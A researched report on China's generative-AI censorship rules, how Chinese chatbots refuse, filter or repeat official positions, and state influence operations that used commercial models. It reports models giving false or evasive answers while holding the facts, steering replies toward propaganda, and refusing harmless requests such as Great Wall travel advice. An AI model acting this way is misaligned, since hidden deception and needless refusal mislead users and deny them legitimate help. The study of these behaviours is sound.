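# Generative AI and authoritarian information control: censorship in models and state propaganda

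## China's 2023 rules for generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Authoritarian governments have reason to control it, both to keep it from giving citizens information that newspapers and social media may not publish and to write and spread their own messages. Much of the evidence on this kind of censorship comes from China, which was among the first countries to regulate the technology.

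Most of these systems are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word and so become able to answer questions and write. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of building one, the model learns from text that developers gather mostly from the web. In post-training, developers shape how it answers by showing it sample replies, rewarding the replies they prefer, and teaching it which requests to decline. Declining to answer is called a refusal. Politics can enter at either stage. Text that a government has removed from the web never reaches pretraining, and post-training can teach a model not to discuss things it did learn. Some developers publish the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run or alter such an open-weight model on their own computers.

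Chinese officials leave most censorship to companies, an arrangement that Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, call delegated enforcement. Technology companies monitor and remove content on their own platforms, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down. A company that is unsure exactly what is prohibited has good reason to remove more than the rules require. The rules for generative AI extend this arrangement from posts written by people to text generated by AI.

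### The Interim Measures

The central text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the measures jointly with the state planning commission, the ministries of education, science, industry and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. The CAC approved them on 23 May 2023, according to its own publication of the text (2023), and they took effect on 15 August. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, trace the measures to March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and January 2023 rules on synthetic media. Both already required companies with influence over public opinion to file their algorithms with regulators.

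The CAC's draft, released for comment in April 2023, was stricter than the final rules. It required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model can promise, and held providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data. It also gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final text requires providers only to "employ effective measures" to raise accuracy, and it drops the three-month deadline and the separate scale of fines.

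Under Article 2, the Measures cover services that generate content for the public in mainland China, including foreign services that reach mainland users. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so a laboratory can train an uncensored model and a bank can run one for its staff. Article 20 lets the CAC call on other agencies to take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. China had begun to block ChatGPT in February 2023, before the Measures existed.

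The final rules kept the political clause while softening other provisions. Article 4 obliges everyone who provides or uses these services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", which are twelve values the Chinese Communist Party officially promotes: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. This list gives an engineer almost no guidance, and the prohibitions that follow it matter more. They cover content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system", "harming the nation's image" or "undermining national unity and social stability", along with terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The article makes no exception for accuracy, so it could prohibit an accurate account of a famine or a crackdown for harming the nation's image.

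Other articles make the provider responsible for this. Article 9 treats it as the producer of whatever its model generates, so a chatbot company cannot argue, as a social network might, that someone else wrote the offending content. Articles 7 and 8 require lawful sources for training data, steps to improve its "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", and clear rules and training for the workers who label it. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can require providers to explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work.

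Article 17 requires services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms before launch. This wording almost certainly covers a general chatbot open to everyone, but it is narrower than Pan and Xu's reading that the Measures require government approval of every Chinese model before release. Article 21 bases penalties on existing statutes, chiefly the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Criminal prosecution is also possible.

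### How a vague duty becomes a test

TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, set the limits on how many bad answers a model may give, which the 2023 rules leave open. The limits first appeared in technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which has been in force since 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei's cloud company and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. Both texts break the duties of Article 4 into 31 risks. Eight fall under violating core socialist values and repeat the article's prohibitions nearly word for word. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest concern commercial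 wrongs, individual rights and unreliable answers.

Under the 2025 standard, a company that wants to open a chatbot to the public must check its training text for "illegal and unhealthy information". Before collecting from a source, such as a web domain, it samples the content, and it may not use the source if more than 5 per cent is such information. It samples again after collecting, then filters everything it keeps. Assessors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 per cent must be clean, and run automatic checks on at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98 per cent must be clean. The 2024 document also barred companies from training on any information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, but this ban no longer appears among the 2025 standard's rules on data sources.

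The start-up also needs a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries, which it must update at least once a week. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political risks and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides how to distribute the other 7,500. Companies keep their lists private, but in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), the Central European Institute of Asian Studies supposes that they include the names of top leaders, the Tiananmen crackdown, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan.

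For the main examination, the start-up writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, including at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk, and refreshes it monthly. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random and read the model's answers. Automatic checks cover the answers to a second draw of the same size. In each draw, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of every listed risk.

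The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's own output before any further processing. The start-up therefore cannot pass by adding a service filter, which is separate software that blocks questions or answers, to a model that answers freely. It has to change the model itself. The standard's suggested methods include extra training on examples that annotators have labelled for safety, and optimising the model against a bank of risky questions before testing it again. The second method comes close to training the model on the test questions.

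Assessors use two further question banks, of at least 500 questions each, to test what the model refuses. One contains questions the model should refuse, such as obvious attempts to draw out illegal content, and the other contains questions it should answer. Assessors ask the model at least 300 questions from each bank.

| What the assessors check | Threshold | Result on the smallest permitted sample |
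|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | at least 90% | no more than 100 failures in 1,000 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | at least 95% | at least 285 in 300 |
| Refusals of questions it should answer | at most 5% | no more than 15 in 300 |

The start-up's difficulty lies in the bank of questions its model should answer, which must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". A cautious company would prefer its chatbot to say nothing about these subjects, but the 5 per cent ceiling on refusals rules that out, and an answer that harms the national image counts as a failure in the main examination. The safe course left is to train the model to discuss the political system and the country's history within official limits, so the rules shape what it says as well as what it withholds. The ceiling's effect depends on who writes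 the questions. CEIAS thinks the companies most likely do, in which case a model could pass while still refusing many harmless questions close to sensitive ones.

Under the 2024 document, the start-up could assess itself or hire an outside assessor. It had to record a finding for every provision, and a self-assessment needed the signatures of the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for its safety and legal parts. The start-up then submitted the report with its filing. After launch, it must monitor what users type, employ staff to monitor the quality of answers, and repeat the assessment after important updates. It must also suspend users who persist in asking forbidden questions. The 2024 document set the limit at three such inputs in a row or five in a day, but the 2025 standard lets the provider set the number.

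The 2025 standard is recommended, not mandatory, as the letters GB/T in its name indicate. Its 90 per cent pass rate is in the main text, but the refusal rates and the size of the keyword list are in an appendix marked "for reference". In the 2024 version, the pass rates and refusal rates were requirements, while the list sizes were recommendations that could not change the overall verdict. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies compete and release new models. CEIAS calls the standards "not merely advisory", because a provider needs to satisfy them to get its service approved. On the political tests, CEIAS's view is more convincing, because the 2025 standard lists filing among the procedures it supports, and a company that wants to launch has little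 to gain by arguing over the status of an appendix.

### Registration and enforcement

A filing is nominally a notification, but in practice it takes time. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reported that new one-on-one guidance for applicants had reduced the average to two months in Beijing. By then Beijing had filed 216 models, more than any other place in the country.

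The register has still grown quickly. Pan and Xu cite 238 filings in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 additions in 2025. The latest count comes from a Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) notice of 20 November 2026, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps that only call a registered model go through a lighter procedure with local offices, and the CAC counts them separately.

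| Date | Services filed | Apps registered locally | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | derived from MLex |
| November 2025 | 611 | 306 | CEIAS |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

These services had more than 700 million users by late 2026, according to a Spanish news agency report in ABC Color, *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026). The political tests have clearly not stopped companies from offering generative AI. However, the register lists only the services that passed, so it doesn't show how many companies gave up or changed their models to qualify.

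The CAC also checks services after launch. Specialised CAC teams audited language models and closely examined how often they gave "appropriate responses" on politically sensitive matters, according to a Carnegie Endowment report quoted by Pan and Xu. A public campaign began on 30 April 2025. It was planned to run for three months in two phases, according to Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign*, and the first phase would cover illegal AI applications, the labelling of synthetic content and platforms' ability to detect it. By late June the CAC had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items and closed nearly 3,700 accounts, according to MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025).

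Those totals are a poor measure of political censorship because they also include face-swapping, cloned voices and missing labels. The CAC gave more detail in its account of the Beijing part of the campaign, which Pan and Xu quote. It reported that BaiChuan, a developer of language models, had stopped using "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for collecting text from the web. The companies 360 and DeepInsight Technology had tuned their software to block "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately. The CAC presented these companies as examples of compliance and mentioned no fines against them. Their changes to training data and filtering are the ones the standards call for.

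A four-month campaign followed on 30 April 2026. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) listed disinformation and low-grade "digital swill" among its targets, and said officials would check whether large models were registered and had working safety reviews. The first phase reached more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* links the results to Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek, so the inspections now extend to some of the country's best-known developers.

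### Rules added since 2023

The Interim Measures remain in force under their original name, and the CAC's notice of November 2026 still cites them as the basis for filing. The government has since added other rules alongside them. Binding rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. On 28 October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, one of the laws under which Article 21 penalties are imposed. The amended law has applied since 1 January 2026 and includes a clause on AI, as Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025) reported. In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued separate interim measures for chatbots that imitate human companions, summarised in GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). These measures took effect in July.

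In July 2026 the CAC reopened public comment on a draft that would fully revise its general rules for internet services. According to Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the draft has 94 articles and would make core socialist values a guiding principle for every online service. It also has a new section on AI, which would forbid anyone to use algorithms to disrupt online opinion or evade supervision.

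China has no general AI law. The state planning commission said in July 2026 that it would speed up work on one. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws that the legislature adopted on 6 November, but a general AI law is not among them.

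## What Chinese chatbots withhold and what they say instead

A company can keep a chatbot within China's rules by training the model to censor its answers, by adding a filter to the service around the model, or both. The official tests apply to the model, but the large services use filters too, because training never makes a language model fully predictable. People who download an open-weight model avoid the company's filter but still get the effects of its training.

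### Filters around the model

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues tested the filters of five popular services in March 2025 for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). They worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 questions likely to trigger a block. Each question was written in English, simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan and Hong Kong), for a total of 240. A program typed every question into each service's website five times, in a new chat each time. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's servers to compare what the servers sent with what the page displayed.

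The first check is on the question, before the model writes anything. At this stage, all the services except Baidu-Chat blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese. They also blocked a question about the meaning of "May 35th", code for 4 June, the date of the crackdown.

If the question passes, the service may search the web. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before sending any search results. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also sometimes stopped after the links had reached the user's computer. Some of those links led to Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, which China's national firewall blocks.

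The last check runs while the model is writing. When asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping, and the server sent the full answer to the browser. The page then replaced it with a warning that the text "may contain inappropriate content". Users can sometimes read such an answer briefly before it disappears. Baidu-Chat's server also sent complete answers, but the page cut most of the text and sometimes showed only a word or two.

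The services differed widely in how much they blocked. The table shows how many questions each one blocked in at least one of the five runs.

| Service | Company | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | Baidu | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | Moonshot AI | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
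| Qwen | Alibaba | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

When DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi or Qwen blocked a question at the first check, it did so in all five runs. Blocks on answers were much less consistent. Of the 349 questions that had an answer blocked at least once, only 29 had it blocked every time. A model words its answer differently each time, and the filter reacts to the wording. Web searches may also make blocking less predictable. Among questions that passed the first check, DeepSeek answered 88 per cent when it skipped the search and 22 per cent when it completed one. Material from the web may have triggered the filter, but DeepSeek may also have searched mostly on the more sensitive questions. Baidu-Chat showed the opposite pattern.

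Doubao may still censor its answers despite its low count. Ablove and colleagues counted only what the filters blocked, and a model that has learned to refuse or to repeat the official position leaves little for a filter to block. They also worked from outside mainland China, so they could not tell whether users there face stricter filters.

### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu queried models through the interfaces that software developers use, rather than through chatbot websites. These interfaces can have their own filters, so the results don't perfectly isolate the effects of training, but they reflect the model itself much more closely than website results do. The study covered four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025) and five American ones from OpenAI and Meta. Its 145 questions drew on events that Chinese censors had removed from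 social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Nearly every model received the whole set in 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. CEIAS later gave the Chinese range as 30 to 60 per cent, which leaves out ChatGLM. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were generally shorter.

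Some of their answers were also false. One model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist, which he is. Another described internet censorship as management "in accordance with the law" and left out the firewall. A third identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

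The accuracy figures are less striking than these examples. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 per cent, within the American models' range of 6 to 10 per cent. A model might also invent a biography for Liu because his name was rare in its pretraining data, as language models do for obscure people everywhere. In that case, the censorship happened years earlier, when officials removed his name from the Chinese web.

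But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese models can hold facts that they deny. This is why *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses them to study dishonesty in AI. CEIAS also describes a 2025 paper by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, who found sensitive facts in DeepSeek's written reasoning that the final answer omitted or reworded.

### Is regulation the cause?

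Pan and Xu think Chinese companies restrict their models because the government requires it, and they test this view against several alternatives. One is that Chinese models learn from Chinese text, from which decades of censorship have removed material. If so, they should do much better in English. Both Chinese and American models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between the two groups of models. Missing Chinese text therefore can't account for the whole gap.

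The gap might instead exist because Chinese models are technically weaker or their developers are cautious in general. To check, Pan and Xu picked 30 less-sensitive topics from their list, and the gap narrowed sharply on these. This is good evidence against general weakness or caution. It is weaker evidence against the explanation that text is missing from the training data, because the researchers also checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each topic. If Baidu covers a topic, a Chinese model's training data probably does too.

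Timing is their third piece of evidence. The ChatGLM version they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less than the Chinese models released later. But this is a single model, and it came from an academic setting, which may have made its developers less strict.

This evidence is all observational. The rules applied to all Chinese developers of public chatbots at once, and Pan and Xu did not follow one company's models from before the rules to after them. They say their study does not establish a causal link. Regulation is still the most likely main cause, because the law requires companies to restrict the same subjects their models don't answer questions about, and none of the alternative explanations predicts that pattern as well.

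Over-cautious chatbots can refuse questions about subjects that no regulator had in mind. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect the reason was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

### From refusal to endorsement

Most of the models in that study are now three years old, and newer ones behave differently. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the language model testing company Vals AI, put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. DeepSeek's latest model still refused many of them. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, and often endorsed official positions instead. Some also criticised the government. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and cited documentation by the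 United Nations, journalists and academic researchers.

Ozerov measures "pro-China lean" on a scale from −1 to +1. An answer leans towards China if it agrees with official positions, describes the government in terms a Western liberal democrat would find favourable, or sides with government authority on a question of values. A mixed answer scores zero. Readers can choose whether to count a refusal as zero, count it as +1 or exclude it.

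This scale takes Western liberal democracy as its point of reference, and it measures agreement rather than accuracy. A true statement that matches Beijing's position can raise a model's score, and a muddled answer can score zero just as a careful one can. The treatment of refusals matters most for DeepSeek, whose refusals look like balance if scored as zero and like support for the government if scored as +1. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how far any of them can be trusted.

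Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes a test that the German company Aleph Alpha published on 28 September 2026. Aleph Alpha asked AI models 967 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China and sorted the answers into balanced accounts, official doctrine, evasions and refusals. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers between 17 and 41 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the American model Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 per cent for the French Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions.

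Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in these results. It sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies, and LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) reports that it has launched its own open-weight model. Its ranking therefore deserves some caution, but Ozerov also found that DeepSeek refuses often while most of its Chinese rivals don't.

The official tests allow a model to refuse no more than 5 per cent of acceptable political questions, which may explain the move away from refusals. DeepSeek can refuse as much as it does and still pass, provided it answers the questions in that part of the test. However, Pan and Xu, Ozerov and Aleph Alpha used different questions and scoring, so their results can't show how large the shift has been. Some model families have also moved the other way. Colville, Yang and colleagues found in *Guided Intelligence* that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen massacre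 in several languages, while the newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered.

An endorsement is harder for users to notice than a refusal. Colville and colleagues distinguish "hard propaganda", which uses slogans and blunt statements of the official position, from "soft propaganda", which plays down criticism and stresses achievements. Earlier work by their research group, the China Media Project, suggests how developers might produce soft propaganda. According to CEIAS, the group got Qwen3 to list its instructions for questions about China, which included "Focus on China's achievements and contributions to the world". For questions about the United States, Kenya and Belgium, the instructions were to be neutral and objective. A model may invent an account of its own instructions, but this one is consistent with the answers.

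The language of the question changes the results considerably. In Ozerov's tests, most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China in simplified Chinese than in English, and the difference was much larger for Chinese models. In one exception, reported in Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, the China Media Project asked Qwen whether negative foreign opinion is a threat to China's national security and got more open answers in Chinese and Danish than in English.

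Telling a model that it was working for a company in the United States generally reduced its lean, as did running a Chinese model as a coding agent instead of a chatbot. Forcing models to answer yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially, and the models then wrote more often in their reasoning about which answer the tester expected. A single score for a Chinese model therefore means little without the language and setting in which the model was tested.

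### Answers about other countries

China's rules focus on what models say about China, but their training also affects answers about other places. In April 2026 CEIAS tested DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 with 40 questions about each of 37 countries and entities. The topics ranged from food and geography to elections, protests and the war in Ukraine. Claude, an American model, scored each answer from 0 (stayed on the subject) to 3 (barely mentioned the country and read like official Chinese rhetoric).

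When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia, then turned to the leadership of the Communist Party and "a community with a shared future for mankind", a slogan of Xi Jinping's. On sensitive topics, Kimi changed the subject in this way in about one answer in three, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Qwen and GLM did so much less often in English. Across all topics in English, 551 answers, just under one in ten, scored 2 or 3. The official language depended on the topic of the question. Questions about culture and geography did not prompt it, but a question about the political opposition could, whether the country was a friend of China or a rival.

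The problem was far worse in Mandarin. On the ten most sensitive topics, the average share of answers scoring 2 or 3 rose from 24 per cent in English to 59 per cent in Mandarin. GLM's share rose from 8 to 62 per cent, while Qwen's was about 14 per cent in both languages.

CEIAS analysed Taiwan separately and found significant censorship in 81 per cent of 160 answers. Even harmless questions could draw political answers. When asked about the island's national cuisine, Qwen began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

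The exact percentages may not hold if the models are used in other ways. CEIAS reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes questions on to various hosting companies, some of which may add instructions or use altered versions. CEIAS also asked each question only once in each language and used an AI model to score the answers. However, Aleph Alpha saw similar behaviour. When asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's management of the internet.

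### Products built on Chinese models

Many people who use a Chinese model don't know it. Developers can take an open-weight model, train it further and sell the result under their own name, and the licences often don't require them to say where it came from. In the first half of 2025, 39 per cent of the adapted models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were built on Qwen models.

For *Guided Intelligence*, a study funded by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some building on Chinese models. They found none completely free of official guidance. They asked each question only a few times, so their qualitative study can show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

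One of the companies was Abeja, a Japanese firm that builds on Qwen2.5 and has received government grants. Asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, its model produced an answer in Chinese. One reply described the model as a product of Alibaba Cloud and as "inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government". Its answer about the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, acknowledged Japanese control. When the researchers added the Chinese name for the islands, the answer described them as Chinese territory since ancient times.

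NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, builds on DeepSeek. When asked in English about the history of Taiwan as "its own country", it gave a balanced answer, but adding a stray apostrophe to "its" brought back the official Chinese position. Further training had evidently masked the original behaviour without removing it. Ozerov found a similar pattern in versions of Qwen that developers had retrained to reduce its bias. Some scored lower for bias, but the old positions still sometimes appeared.

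Removing the company's filter doesn't necessarily produce franker answers. Colville and colleagues compared two versions of Kimi-K2-Thinking, one on Hugging Face without internet access and one on Moonshot's international website that could search the web. The Hugging Face version closely followed the government's position on Xinjiang, religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. The website version gave balanced answers on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On Xinjiang, it began an answer using foreign sources, then stopped and refused, much like the blocked answers that Ablove and colleagues recorded. A developer who downloads the model avoids the website's filter but loses the search results that had improved some answers.

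Other governments' sensitivities can enter when developers adapt a Chinese model. Colville and colleagues tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5. In English it gave the facts about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable.

Chinese models may also influence models that don't descend from them, because developers often train new models partly on text written by existing ones. Aleph Alpha found the Chinese party line in 17 per cent of the answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2. It attributes this to about 3,500 training examples, out of 9.3 million, that DeepSeek and Qwen models had generated. Such a small share could have had this effect only if the rest of the data contained little on the same subjects. Jarvis AI treats the explanation as Aleph Alpha's interpretation, and confirming it would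 require retraining the model without those examples.

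## State influence operations that used generative AI

Governments that restrict chatbots at home can also use them to reach people abroad. An influence operation is an attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it, often through fake social media accounts or websites that pose as independent news outlets. Such operations are much older than language models. Most public evidence of AI use in these operations comes from the companies that sell the models, which ban the accounts involved and then describe what the users typed.

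### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that in mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, which was to attack her over immigration, the cost of living and supposed far-right sympathies, stir up anger about American tariffs, and spread positive comments about Inner Mongolia.

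The operators evidently went ahead without ChatGPT. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report had much the same structure as the plan but left out Inner Mongolia.

OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag named in the status report and found it on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site, alongside memes linking Takaichi to the far right. The posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, and hardly anyone saw them. On one YouTube channel, no video had more than four views by late November. Posts on X typically drew no reaction, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv reached 108 views. The investigators probably missed some of the posts, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

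The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a much larger effort, called "cyber special operations", against critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad. One report claimed 300 operators in the user's province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere, which implies at least hundreds of staff nationally. The teams reportedly ran thousands of accounts, many of them fake, and had more than 100 tactics. The user also said that teams ran AI models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on their own computers, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

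Investigators could match some of the other claims to public evidence. The user described spreading a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of the dissident Jie Lijian, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023. Investigators could not check others, such as the claim that operators had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident. The user was writing status reports and may have exaggerated the unit's work, but the reports also included poor results. Of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 drew over 300 shares or comments.

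### Why some operations travel further

OpenAI and other investigators rate operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure published by the Brookings Institution. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Three operation has spread through several communities on several platforms, and a Category Four operation has reached mainstream media. The top two categories require evidence of even wider attention or real-world effects. The scale measures how far material spread, so a high rating doesn't mean anyone believed it.

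OpenAI did not rate the Chinese campaign, but it rated two pro-Russian operations in the same report. The first, "No Bell", used ChatGPT to write long articles and social media posts that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. African news websites published many of the articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen in Norway. Investigators found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he exists. His photograph matched one of a law student in St Petersburg. The operation's Facebook pages had small followings, but OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Four because news outlets had carried the articles.

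The second operation, "Fish Food", supplied posts to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, and to accounts with no declared link to Rybar. In one case a user generated seven posts with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. The most popular had over 150,000 views, on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least popular had 57 views, on an account with 827 followers. Six posts are a small sample, but they came from the same prompt, so the writing can hardly explain so large a gap. OpenAI's scale can place an article in a little-read newspaper in a higher category than a post seen by thousands, and OpenAI rated this operation at the top of Category Three, below "No Bell", although its posts probably had far more readers.

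OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes Chinese accounts that used its models. One group posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. Another group attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and asked ChatGPT for cartoons that showed Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. The accounts had little audience, and OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest level on the scale it uses to assess the impact of influence operations.

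A Russian campaign instead tried to gain credibility through the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the institute's website, but not the articles on it. The website had an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia, and it listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among the institute's experts. Investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three. The institute disputed press coverage of the findings, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* notes that the institute's statement did not address UNICEF's denial that the two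 were partners.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes nine influence operations, some run by governments and others by private firms or political groups. Most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came through state media, since operators who already control a broadcaster don't need to build an audience. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to prepare daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created. Anthropic rated that operation Category Four. It gave only a Category Two rating to an operation in which a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages.

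OpenAI gave its highest rating so far, Category Five, to a Russian operation in Latin America that it disclosed in October 2026 and called "Dark Clark". None of the five operations in the company's first report had scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that the operators ran a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center and spread fake audio recordings. One recording, spread during protests in Bolivia, featured what sounded like a water company employee warning that the government would cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government had to deny the claim.

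People did much of the work in this operation. The centre's Latin American staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and much of what it published was their own research, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior, though they also used it to forge leaked documents (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

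OpenAI also disclosed an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles by invented journalists in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. It rated the operation Category Four, though many of the articles drew few comments or reactions. The operators behaved like a commercial firm working for a client, but OpenAI did not identify the client.

### What AI adds

Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, argued in 2024 remarks carried by LAist that AI helps propagandists write more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, which is distribution. The later cases mostly support him, but they don't establish how much the extra writing helps. The best evidence on that comes from a site whose operators switched to AI while it was running.

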